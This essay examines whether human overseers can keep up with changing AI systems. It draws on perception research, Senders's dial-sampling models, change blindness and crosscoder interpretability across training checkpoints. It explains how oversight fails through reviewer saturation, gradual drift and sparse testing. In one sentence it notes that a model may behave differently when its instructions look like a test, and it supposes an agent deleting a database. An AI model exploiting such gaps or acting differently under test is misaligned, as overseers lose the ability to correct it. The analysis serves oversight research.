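# Can human overseers keep up with the rate at which AI systems change?

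## What does it mean for an overseer to keep up with a changing AI system?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means understanding what an AI system or project is doing and using that understanding to check, correct or stop it. Doctors do this when they review a program's reading of a scan, and engineers do it when they read code that an AI system has written. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. The term usually refers to people watching a system while it runs, according to *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025). This kind of oversight works best when a system stays the same long enough for someone to learn it, but current AI systems mostly don't. Developers retrain them and replace them with new versions, and the systems themselves now do work that changes other things. As a result, an overseer's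 understanding of a system may be out of date within a month.

Recent definitions of oversight agree on its core but differ in what they count as success. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) is concerned with AI systems that do AI research, and defines oversight of that research as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) starts from settings like hospitals and air traffic control, and defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce risk. Under this definition, oversight is effective only if harm becomes less likely or less severe, so a reviewer's understanding is not enough on its own.

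Under both definitions, an overseer needs both knowledge and power. Ditz and colleagues call these epistemic access and causal power, terms they take from earlier work, and add that overseers must also be in command of themselves (not exhausted or under threat) and want to do the job properly. Power is often missing. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), an outsider to most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. So an outside researcher could follow every change at a laboratory and still not have oversight of it.

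### From a change to a response

Suppose a hospital uses a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans, and an update makes it raise more false alarms. To keep up, a radiologist has to notice the change and work out its cause, which could be the update, a new scanner or an unusual run of patients. She then has to judge whether the problem is serious enough to act on. If it is, she has to override a single report or get the hospital to suspend the program.

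Gaube and colleagues use a diagnostic case much like this one and describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. They divide monitoring further, because a person can miss a warning sign on the screen, or see it and misread it. Engineers have long divided the problem in similar ways. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions a machine could take over from a person into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

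Each step takes time, and the times add up. An overseer keeps up with a particular change if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{judge}} + t_{\text{act}} \le t_{\text{window}}$$

where the window is the time between the change and the moment when a response can no longer affect the outcome. The sum matters because most proposals for better oversight speed up only one term. An alarm that cuts noticing from a week to a second achieves little if understanding takes a month and the window is a fortnight.

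The window also depends on what the overseer is trying to prevent. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects an output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, where someone studies days or weeks of results and then has the system redesigned or retrained. The radiologist who spots the false alarms after three weeks is too late to help the patients from those weeks but can still help later ones.

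### Wiener's worry and Samuel's reply

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener conceded that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he argued that they may understand it too late. A machine that works much faster than its makers may finish its task long before they understand how it did so, and by then their criticism is useless. He compared this to a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit the wall.

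On this view, a working off switch is not enough. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand, because he cannot sense what position his body is in. Similarly, with a machine that handles its data faster than people can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His industrial example was a bottle factory set to maximise production, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. The owner finds out too late because the news reaches him slowly, not because the factory is especially fast. Wiener thought that similar trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

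As evidence that machines could surpass their makers, Wiener pointed to checkers (draughts) programs that learned from experience. The best known was by Arthur Samuel, an American computer scientist. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a program could learn to beat the person who wrote it after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. The program started with the rules, a sense of direction and a list of factors that might matter, but no information about how much weight to give each factor.

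Samuel replied in *Science* that September, disagreeing with the moral Wiener drew. In the passages that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, he insists that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Wiener had already urged readers to reject this attitude in his article.

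Samuel (1981) remained critical of Wiener in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on an earlier Wiener paper. He wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had turned out largely unjustified. In a draft of the comment, Samuel accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings.

Samuel had a fair case on the record of those twenty years, but his argument about will does not refute the argument about time. Even if every move of the checkers program followed from rules he wrote, he could not have predicted what weights it would settle on, and he would still have lost the game. A person had drawn up the program's list of factors, so a person could read what it had learned about each. Overseers of modern AI models have lost that advantage because the models come with no such list.

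### What is changing

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a procedure runs the network on text or tasks, adjusts the weights slightly so that the results score better, and repeats this a vast number of times. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and an overseer who looked at them before and after an adjustment would learn almost nothing.

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and comparing them is the obvious way to study how the model changes. But it is hard to find something in a checkpoint that a person can read. Researchers therefore often study the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes text. A single number in such a list tends to play a part in many unrelated concepts, but certain combinations of the numbers, called directions, are easier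 to interpret. A feature is a direction that tends to stand for one recognisable concept or pattern, such as text in French or an apology.

To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the model's activity into many features, few of them active at once. If *x* is the activity at some point in the text, the sparse autoencoder approximates it as

$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

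Here each *d* is a feature's direction, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a fixed starting point. Training rewards a close match to *x* and pushes most *f* values to zero. People (or other AI models) then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature.

An overseer can act on a statement like "A feature for flattery appeared between these two checkpoints", but not on a list of a billion changed weights. However, the features match *x* only approximately, so they can miss a change, and each label is someone's guess about what a direction means.

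Users and regulators see a released system change in one step, on the day the developer replaces the old version, even though the weights may have shifted gradually over months. The developer may also have changed the standing instructions, the safety filters or the tools around the model, and inspecting the weights would reveal none of that. For the most part, outsiders can compare only the behaviour of the two versions, by giving both the same tests. They may not have long to do it. Gaube and colleagues list shorter cycles from development to deployment among the things that now make oversight harder.

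Overseers also have to keep up with the changes that AI systems make to other things. An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps on its own, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Its weights can stay the same throughout a job while it rewrites files, runs experiments and makes decisions that later work depends on. Features and checkpoints are of limited use for tracking these changes. Someone has to read the work, and there is a lot of it. Chan and colleagues cite company figures from early 2026, according to which AI generated half of the new code at Google.

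These changes affect one another when agents do AI research. An agent's edit to training code today changes how the next model's weights are updated, and so what the next version is like. An overseer who reads only the release notes sees the effect of that edit months later, when it is no longer easy to correct.

### Too much to read, and too late to matter

People who say that nobody can keep up with AI may mean that there is too much to look at, or that events move too quickly for anyone to respond. The first is a problem of volume and the second a problem of delay, and either can occur alone. The saved records of a finished training run contain far more than anyone will ever read, but nothing urgent is happening. If an agent deletes a company's database with one short command, there is little to read, but the data is gone within a second and a person needs two seconds to read the command.

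The remedies differ accordingly. Extra reviewers help with volume but would not help in the database case, which needs a measure set up beforehand, such as a rule that the agent must ask before acting. *Who Can Say No?* cites stock exchanges, which stop trading at a preset level when prices move faster than people can think. It also distinguishes building systems that nobody understands from building them faster than anyone can check, and argues that the limits of science do not make that speed inevitable.

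When changes arrive faster than people can review them, the backlog causes delay. If agents submit 60 pull requests a day (proposed changes to a program's code, which someone reviews before merging) and reviewers can properly read 40, then after ten working days 200 are waiting, and a new one will wait five days for its turn. Few organisations would accept such a queue, so reviewers would more likely skim. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation. Reviewers come to trust the output too readily, and repeated requests for approval wear them down until they approve by reflex. This can happen well before any visible failure. Because skimming keeps the queue short, a manager who measured only delay would think oversight was fine.

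Some overseers face both problems severely. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) considers investigators who would search public sources for signs that people are losing control of an AI system. Their investigations take hours, days or weeks, and there are more possible signals than analysts could process in time. The paper concludes that AI would have to do the initial screening, and people would interpret the results and make the decisions.

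### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues measure how far behind overseers are by the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight an AI project needs (oversight demand) and the oversight it actually gets. Oversight capacity is how much oversight people could provide, given their expertise, time and tools. The gap compares demand with actual oversight rather than capacity because an organisation can leave capacity unused, to save money or out of carelessness.

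Suppose a team's agents propose 100 code changes in a week, and 60 of them are risky enough to need a careful human reading. The reviewers have the capacity to read 50 of those 60, but with a deadline coming they read 35. That leaves a gap of 25 between the demand for review and the review done. Diligence could have closed 15 of that gap, but closing the other 10 would have taken more people or better tools.

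If the agents then double their output and the share of risky changes stays the same, demand rises to 120. The agents have also taken over routine work, which gives the reviewers time to read 80 changes, and this time they read all 80. They are doing more than twice as much oversight as before, but the gap has grown from 25 to 40. If the agents also became so reliable that only one change in five needed careful reading, demand would drop to 40 and the gap would disappear.

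Chan and colleagues see reasons why oversight could become easier or harder, and do not claim to know which will prove stronger. Agents leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not tolerate. But companies may keep fewer researchers, those who remain may lose the close knowledge of the code that lets them spot errors, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. Time that automation frees may also go into making AI more capable, which increases the demand for oversight. They propose metrics to find out, and track changes in demand rather than its absolute level, since people disagree about how much expense and delay oversight is worth. The figure of 60 in the example also depends on such a judgement.

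### Perceptual bandwidth

Part of oversight capacity lies in the individual overseer, and we can call this part "perceptual bandwidth." The phrase comes from the study of how people use computers, where it had another meaning. In *Perceptual User Interfaces*, Reeves and Nass (2000) described an interface as having more perceptual bandwidth if it engaged more of the senses, or engaged them more richly, for example by adding speech and touch to typing and pictures. They doubted that more was always better. They observed, for instance, that people shown many visual changes in a short sequence pay less attention, because the sequence becomes too complex to follow.

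Perceptual bandwidth here describes the person, not the interface. It means how much change a person can notice and take in per unit of time. The term is not established in AI research, and it covers only the early part of the overseer's job, which is noticing a change and beginning to understand it. An overseer could take in every change to a system and still judge badly or lack the authority to act.

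It is also narrower than oversight capacity. A company that hires ten more reviewers has more capacity, but each reviewer still sees no more per hour than before. Splitting up the work doesn't always make up for this individual limit. Gaube and colleagues point out that some warning signs emerge only in aggregate or are scattered across a system's parts. Ten people who each read a tenth of the changes can therefore all miss a pattern that spans the full set.

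## How much change can a person notice and take in?

Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured parts of perceptual bandwidth, such as how fast people read, how many moving pointers they can watch at once, and how large a change they can miss when it happens in front of them. No single experiment measures all of it, and it has no agreed unit. The subjects looked at keyboards, dials and pictures, not AI systems, so applying the results to overseers requires some care.

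### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed most of a century of measurements and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about a billion. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Twenty such questions can pick out one item from about a million (2<sup>20</sup>).

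To compute a rate, they count the outcomes *N* that a person could have distinguished or produced in a task and divide by the time *t* it took:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\log_2 N}{t}$$

In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits of information. Tommy Cherry inspected his cube for about 5.5 seconds before a record solve in 2023, so he took in about 11.8 bits per second.

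The formula needs adjusting when some outcomes are more likely than others, as in typing. Most readers can guess the letter that comes after "keyboar", so typing it conveys almost no information. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit per character after accounting for this predictability. An expert who types 120 five-letter words a minute therefore produces about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when copying random letters, so they seem to rely on the predictability.

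The figure of a billion bits per second comes from the eye. A single cone photoreceptor can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has about 6 million cones, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. The retina immediately compresses this, and the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second.

The figure of about 10 bits per second is approximate. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives a range of roughly five to 20, but Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 for memorising binary digits to 28–45 for reading and as much as 50 for recognising objects. Some of the spread comes from differences in how bits are counted. The table lists 13 bits per second for listening to English and 39 for speech across 17 languages, even though people do not talk three times as fast as they listen.

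In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister argues that information enters the brain at about the same rate when people only have to perceive, as the speedcubers do during inspection, so slow fingers don't explain the limit. Zheng and Meister also consider the artist who draws a whole city after one helicopter ride. Even if he got 1,000 buildings right, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in about 10,000 bits over 45 minutes, or about 4 per second.

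Other critics object that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a published comment by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit does not hold for such control and that it carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. But he called the argument for the limit "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and oversight is mostly a conscious task.

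The comparison with the senses is shakier because the two numbers measure different things. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the 10 bits count only distinctions that matter to the task. Hitting the right key slightly harder adds no bits, because the text is the same. The billion bits are what the photoreceptors could transmit, useful or not. So the ratio of 100 million to one does not mean that people miss 100 million useful things for each one they catch.

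The figure of 10 bits per second doesn't directly cap how much change a person can understand, because a few bits can refer to a great deal. Jiang notes that a short sentence can convey rich content when speaker and listener share a background. An engineer who knows a project well learns a lot from "we took out Tuesday's data filter", but a newcomer learns almost nothing. Falling behind may therefore make an overseer fall further behind, because someone who has missed the last ten changes lacks some of the background needed to grasp the eleventh quickly.

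### Reading what one agent writes

For an overseer who has to read an agent's work, reading speed is a more practical measure than bits. Xie and Alanwar cite a figure of 238 words per minute for adults reading non-fiction in English. Suppose an agent writes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, and a token averages three-quarters of a word. Then it writes 4,500 words per minute, about 19 times as fast as a person reads. In an hour it writes 270,000 words, which would take someone more than two eight-hour days to read.

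The 100-token figure is an assumption, and the real ratio could be higher or lower. Agents often stop to wait for a program to run, which lowers the ratio. But code and logs are harder to read than non-fiction, and a company that uses one agent will probably use several. The 19 hours also cover only reading, not working out whether anything is wrong.

At these speeds, a person could read about 5% of the agent's output as it appeared. That might be enough if most of the rest is routine, but someone has to choose which 5% to read without having read the rest.

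### Senders's dials

Many overseers do not read everything and are not supposed to. They check from time to time, as a pilot glances at each instrument in turn, so they need to look often enough. John Senders, a human factors researcher, studied this by asking people to watch a bank of dials with wandering pointers and press a button whenever a pointer passed a limit. *On Senders's Models of Visual Sampling Behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) reviews his experiments and explains the mathematics.

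Senders drove each pointer with a sum of many sine waves so that nobody could predict its path. He controlled how fast it wandered by setting the highest frequency, called the signal bandwidth, *W*. At a bandwidth of 0.48 Hz, the fastest wave makes about one full swing every two seconds.

Senders borrowed the sampling theorem from communications engineering to predict how often people should look. According to the theorem, reconstructing a signal from separate readings requires taking them at more than twice the signal's bandwidth. Eisma and colleagues illustrate this with a signal made of two waves, at 0.03 and 0.48 Hz. Readings taken 0.3, 0.5 or 0.75 times a second give the wrong curve, but one reading a second, just above the required 0.96, recovers the signal perfectly.

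Each look also takes time. If reading a dial takes *D* seconds, the share of a person's attention that it uses up is

$$T = 2 \times W \times D$$

A 0.48 Hz dial that takes 0.3 seconds to read therefore needs 2 × 0.48 × 0.3 = 0.288 of a person's attention. One person can watch three such dials, which need 0.864, but four need 1.152, which is more than a person's full attention. Someone watching four will read at least one of them too rarely for the readings to show all of its pointer's movements.

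Senders gave five people four dials to watch. They looked at each dial at about 2.44 times its bandwidth, slightly above the ideal rate of twice the bandwidth given by the sampling theorem. The correlation between a dial's bandwidth and how often people looked at it was 0.98.

With six dials, the pattern no longer held. Looks per second still rose in a straight line with bandwidth, but the line was about 0.61*W* + 0.18. Because five people is a small sample, Eisma and two colleagues later repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 participants and eye-tracking equipment, and found almost the same line, 0.64*W* + 0.20. By that line, people looked at the fastest dial (0.48 Hz) about once every two seconds, half as often as they should have, and at the slowest (0.03 Hz) more than three times as often as they needed to.

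Going by the number and length of their glances, the participants spent about 96% of their time looking at the dials, yet they still fell behind on the one that moved most. The six dials' bandwidths add up to 1.2 Hz, so at 0.3 seconds a look they should need only 72% of a person's attention. But the participants' glances lasted 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, and with glances that long the dials need about 125%. (Senders expected some lengthening, because two looks in a row at the same dial count as one long glance.) Eisma and colleagues also suggest that the six-dial task was too demanding for people to distribute their attention well.

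Nobody checks dials on a fixed schedule, and Senders called the version of his model that assumed this unrealistic. He compared the real task to reading by a swimming pool while a baby crawls nearby. You look up sooner if the baby was near the edge or heading for it when you last looked, or if the baby is active. The replication confirmed all three effects for dial pointers.

The same reasoning shows how quickly a reading becomes out of date. Suppose a 0.48 Hz pointer typically strays about 100° either side of zero, has a limit at 100°, and was at 70° when last seen. A tenth of a second later, the chance that it is over the limit is 3.6%, so there is little point in checking again. That chance peaks after about half a second. After a full second, the old reading is nearly useless for predicting where the pointer is, and the best guess has fallen to 3°.

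In the replication, people who looked at the right dial at the right time caught more of the crossings, with a correlation of 0.78.

### From dials to models

Senders's formula works in any unit of time, so it can be tried on someone who tests AI models. Suppose that a proper test takes one tester two working days, and that the fastest ups and downs in a model's behaviour take about 14 working days to run their course. Then *W* is 1/14 per day, the model needs testing every seven days, and

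$$T = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{14} \times 2 \approx 0.286$$

This is almost the same as for the dial, and again the tester can follow three models but not four. Three models take up six of every seven working days, and a fourth would require an eighth day. If the models change twice as fast, each one takes 57% of the tester's time, so the tester can follow only one. If better tools cut the test from two days to one at the original pace, the tester can follow six models and have one day in seven left over.

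The sums are right, but the analogy is weak in several places. Most seriously, a new release changes a model in a single jump. A jump has no highest frequency, so no testing schedule is fast enough to satisfy the theorem. A fault that appears on Tuesday and goes away on Thursday can fall between two tests, even if both tests are good. Being told of every release and testing then helps more than testing more often.

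A person watching a dial also has only one number to follow and knows which one it is. A model's behaviour has countless aspects, each test covers a few, and there may be no test for the one that goes wrong. A model may also behave differently when its instructions look like a test, whereas a dial's pointer moves the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

Under the sampling theorem, a full set of readings is enough to reconstruct the signal between them, but the reconstruction uses later readings as well as earlier ones. A historian can work this way, but an overseer who has to decide today whether to suspend a model has only the earlier readings, and must estimate how much the model could have changed since the last one.

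An AI system takes up a share of its overseer's time equal to how often they must check it multiplied by how long each check takes. For one person, these shares cannot total more than 1. If a model came close to failing its last safety test, overseers should retest it sooner than one that passed easily.

### Change blindness

Senders's formula assumes that a person who looks at a dial will read it correctly. Dials make this easy because each has a marked limit for the pointer to cross. Most things an overseer looks at have no such mark, so to notice a change the overseer must compare them with a memory of how they were.

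People are surprisingly bad at noticing change. They can miss even a large visible change, usually because something interrupts their view or draws their attention away. This is called change blindness, and *Change Detection* (Rensink, 2002) describes many ways to produce it. In the flicker method, an experimenter repeatedly alternates two versions of a picture with a brief blank between them. Viewers can have trouble finding the change even when they know there is one. People can also miss a change that happens during a blink, an eye movement or a cut in a film. In one experiment, a researcher asked strangers for directions, and a different researcher took over while something briefly blocked their view. The strangers were poor at noticing the switch.

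According to Rensink, people need focused attention to see a change. Normally a change makes something on the retina move or flash, which draws attention to it. A blank screen masks this signal by producing flashes everywhere. A few splashes elsewhere in the picture also cause some change blindness, even though they don't cover the change. Similarly, users might miss an unadvertised change in a new version of a model that also has a redesigned screen and five advertised features, though none of these experiments tested software.

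People can also attend to only a few things at once. Rensink reports that people watching for a change in orientation can monitor no more than four or five items at a time. The limit for tracking moving objects is similar, at three or four, and extensive practice does not remove it. If several changes happen within a fraction of a second, people can generally see only one of them. Someone responsible for 30 live charts therefore can't watch most of them at any given moment, however diligent they are.

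Rensink distinguishes between seeing a change in progress and seeing that something has changed. In the second case, no movement catches the eye, so the observer has to compare what is there now with what they remember. Overseers of AI are nearly always in this position, because they return to a system after someone has updated it. Programmers have long had software that shows two versions of a text side by side and highlights the lines that differ, which draws the eye as movement would have.

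Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, argues that change blindness is partly due to the limits of peripheral vision rather than attention. Peripheral vision is poor at picking out details in a crowded scene. She and her colleagues showed people the changes in advance, so that they knew what to watch for and where. These viewers still had to look much closer to the right place to see the changes that others had found hard to spot. If she is right, putting important items near one another and clearing away clutter should help more than telling people to concentrate. Whether the limit is attention or peripheral vision, an observer has to look in roughly the right place, and a hard-to-see change gives little guidance about where that is.

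People also expect to be much better at noticing changes than they are. According to Rensink, observers tend to believe they would immediately see any large change in front of them. An overseer's report that nothing seems different is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, and the overseer probably doesn't realize this.

### Slow change blindness

All of these failures involve an interruption or a distraction, but people who watch steadily with an uninterrupted view can also miss a large change if it happens gradually enough. Psychologists call this slow change blindness.

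Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, showed people pictures in which a large central area changed colour over 16 seconds, then tested their memory of it. People who missed the change seemed to have a precise but fragile memory of only the last moments, and a longer-lasting memory that was too coarse to tell the stages of the change apart. So even a viewer who thought to compare the present colour with the original would have had no good memory of the original.

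Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, then asked what people see during such a change. Online participants watched a cartoon couch in a living room while its hue drifted around the colour wheel at 1.5° per second for up to 40 seconds, so the longest trials covered 60°, a sixth of the wheel. Nobody told participants that the couch could change colour, and each saw only one trial, which stopped at a random moment. By combining data from hundreds of people whose trials stopped at different points, Frey and Whitney could chart perception over the whole drift without any participant learning what the experiment was about.

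In one version, participants saw a question about the colour of "THIS couch" while the couch was still on the screen, then picked the colour from a wheel. Of 198 people, 155 (78.3%) said afterwards that they had noticed no change. The colours they picked lagged behind the couch's actual colour by 18° on average. Participants who had watched for the full 40 seconds chose a colour close to the couch's colour about 27 seconds earlier.

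The 78.3% figure includes people who saw the couch for only a few seconds and had little change to notice, because the trials had random lengths. Noticing was related to how long people had watched, so the share who missed the full 60° change may well be lower.

Frey and Whitney attribute the lag to serial dependence, the tendency to see a thing as more like its recent past than it is. Each moment's perception blends in the one before, so each small change looks even smaller. The errors grew as the couch moved further from its starting colour, whereas a simple delay would have produced the same error throughout. They also replaced the couch with a boat of the same hue just before the question. Serial dependence should weaken when the object changes, and the average error did fall, to under 6°. More people (53%) said they had noticed the couch changing colour, although some of them may have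 meant that it had turned into a boat.

The researchers doubt that inattention explains the result, because people chose colours too precisely to have stopped watching, and earlier work suggests that attention makes serial dependence stronger. Serial dependence is also sensible in ordinary life. Couches rarely change colour but the light in a room often does, and noticing every flicker would be exhausting.

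People's answers still leaned toward the past when they knew that the hue could change and that they would have to report it. Frey and Whitney tested 12 such people in the laboratory, with about 195 trials each and a slower drift of 1° per second. The average error was only about 3°, much smaller than in the online experiment, but the two experiments measured hue on different scales and cannot be compared directly. Frey and Whitney also did not ask these participants whether they had noticed the change, so the experiment leaves open whether people who know the task would miss it as often.

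The drifts in these experiments lasted seconds, while an overseer follows a model for months and relies more on written notes and test scores than on eyesight. Nothing in the experiments shows that serial dependence works on that scale. But a reviewer who judges each version of a model only against the one before faces a similar problem, because gradual drift across versions can pass every check. Reviewers can protect against this by keeping something old and fixed for comparison, like the limit that Senders's participants had on each dial.

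### Too fast, too slow and in between

Slower changes are not always easier to notice. Most people missed the couch's change in color, even though they had capacity to spare by two measures. If people could tell apart 16 hues along the couch's path, the whole drift would amount to four bits in 40 seconds, a hundredth of the rate that Zheng and Meister allow. In Senders's terms, the couch was one very slow dial, and the viewer did nothing but watch it.

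People seem to miss changes that come too fast or too slowly. When things change too fast, people cannot read enough or look often enough, so they miss changes they would have recognised if they had looked. They can also watch a very slow change continuously without noticing it, because no moment stands out from the one before. Between these extremes, changes are quick enough to notice and rare enough to leave time for looking. Frey, Koenig and colleagues put both quick and slow changes in the same videos. People noticed the one-second changes fairly easily but usually missed the 16-second colour change.

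None of these experiments measures how well people detect the same change across the whole range of rates, from too fast to too slow, so the rate at which people notice best is unknown even for a change as simple as the colour of a couch. Senders's six dials differed sixteenfold in bandwidth, but the task was to catch a pointer crossing a known limit rather than to notice a drift. Frey and Whitney used two speeds, 1° and 1.5° per second, but in experiments that also differed in other ways. They suspect that people would notice a faster drift despite the smoothing, and they call for experiments at other rates.

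Slowing things down, whether in an animated display or in AI development, gives overseers more time to read, test and think. But if the same total change is spread over more and smaller steps, each step becomes easier to overlook, and the extra time may be wasted unless someone uses it to compare the system with how it was at the start.

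## Can interpretability tools follow a model while it is being trained?

Checkpoints give overseers an exact record of a model at earlier points in training, but nobody can read the weights they contain. To follow the model through training, an overseer needs a tool that makes each checkpoint readable and describes all of them in the same terms. A sparse autoencoder makes one checkpoint readable, but autoencoders trained separately on different checkpoints describe them in different terms.

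### Why separate autoencoders do not line up

Suppose a developer trains one sparse autoencoder on the checkpoint from step 10,000 and another on the checkpoint from step 20,000. Each autoencoder numbers its features arbitrarily, so feature 512 may respond to French text in the first and to commas in the second. The developer could try to pair the features by similarity, but this is error-prone. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that autoencoders with different random starting points learn partly different features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this instability among the known failures of sparse autoencoders.

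If a feature for apologies appears only in the later list, the model may have learned something about apologies, or the later autoencoder may just have divided the same activity into different features.

### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints together. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 to compare layers and models. In 2025, *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues) and *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut) used it to follow models through training.

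The researchers run the same text through every checkpoint. At a given word, each checkpoint *c* produces its own internal activity, *x<sub>c</sub>*. The crosscoder combines all of these into a single set of feature strengths, then uses that shared set to rebuild the activity of each checkpoint:

$$x_c \approx b_c + f_1 d_{1,c} + f_2 d_{2,c} + \dots + f_n d_{n,c}$$

This is the sparse autoencoder's formula with a *c* added to the directions and the starting point. The strengths *f* have no *c*, so feature 512, for example, stands for the same pattern in the text throughout training. Its direction can differ between checkpoints, so the crosscoder can follow a concept even if the model's representation of it changes.

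Training adjusts the crosscoder to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \lVert x_c - \hat{x}_c \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i \lVert d_{i,c} \rVert$$

Here $\hat{x}_c$ is the rebuilt activity, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The other part is a charge for using features, which keeps most of them inactive, and λ sets how heavy the charge is. (Ge and He's groups use more elaborate charges, but the balance is the same.)

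The penalty includes the length of each direction. If it depended only on the strengths, the crosscoder could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

This also makes the lengths informative. Suppose a feature responds to French text with a strength of 2, but the model at step 1,000 has not yet learned to recognise French. A direction of length 1 at that checkpoint would add 2λ to the loss and make the reconstruction worse by including a signal the model does not have. Training therefore shrinks the direction almost to zero at step 1,000 and leaves it long at later checkpoints where the model recognises French.

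The length of a feature's direction, called its decoder norm, thus shows how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint. Plotted over time, it gives the feature's history. These invented figures, scaled so that each feature peaks at 1, show three typical patterns:

| Feature | Step 0 | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 100,000 | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Emerges |
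| B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Persists |
| C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | Fades |

Using one code across checkpoints seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Ge and colleagues found that their crosscoders reconstructed each checkpoint's activations about as well as autoencoders trained on that checkpoint alone, though a crosscoder occasionally split one concept into two features.

### What crosscoders have found

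Ge and colleagues studied two models from the open Pythia family, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints that Pythia's developers released for each. Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most then lasted. Many features also changed direction at about that time, to nearly a right angle from their old direction, so a tool that still looked for a concept in the old direction would have missed it. Features that respond to the preceding word mostly appeared by step 5,000, while those that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

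A decoder norm shows that a feature is present but not whether it affects what the model does. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated how much less a model would favour the correct verb form ("the keys are", not "the keys is") if a feature were switched off. They tested three open models, Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion weights. For each model, they chose four checkpoints from around when its grammar scores or internal activity shifted, and trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on two or three of them at a time.

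They then calculated what share of each feature's effect occurred at each checkpoint. For Pythia, they compared checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training text. A feature for the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so its influence faded. A feature for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students", went from 0.02 to 0.68 and then 0.30. A feature for prepositions had almost all of its effect (0.99) at the last checkpoint.

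Pythia's grammar score rose from about 50%, the level of guessing, to above 90% by 4 billion tokens, then stayed level. Its features kept changing after that, as those for broader grammatical categories gained influence relative to those for word fragments. An overseer who saw only the score would have missed these changes. In BLOOM, some features specific to one language were replaced by features shared across several, though Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

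He and colleagues studied a different part of the model, the readout, which turns internal activity into a score for every possible next token. They trained crosscoders on the readout's weights, so they needed no text. They covered 32 checkpoints from each of four models: OLMo-2-7B and three Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights. In all three Pythia models, the readout reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. OLMo-2-7B's biggest reorganisation also came early, but it could not be clearly distinguished from chance.

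Testing a model's answers can date an ability too late, because the model may represent information internally before it learns to use it in its output. By step 512 of training, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's internal activity whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model's own choice of verb was still no better than chance.

*Lagged Coupling* (2026), which covers six model sizes at eight checkpoints each, reports that representations become readable before they can affect what the model does. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) similarly reports that what a feature responds to settles early, but its influence on predictions continues to change for most of training. Finding a worrying feature early therefore gives an overseer some warning, but the overseer may not know when the feature will start to matter,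 or whether it ever will.

### Sudden changes

Ge and colleagues found that some features grew gradually and others appeared abruptly, so a handful of checkpoints may not be enough to follow them all.

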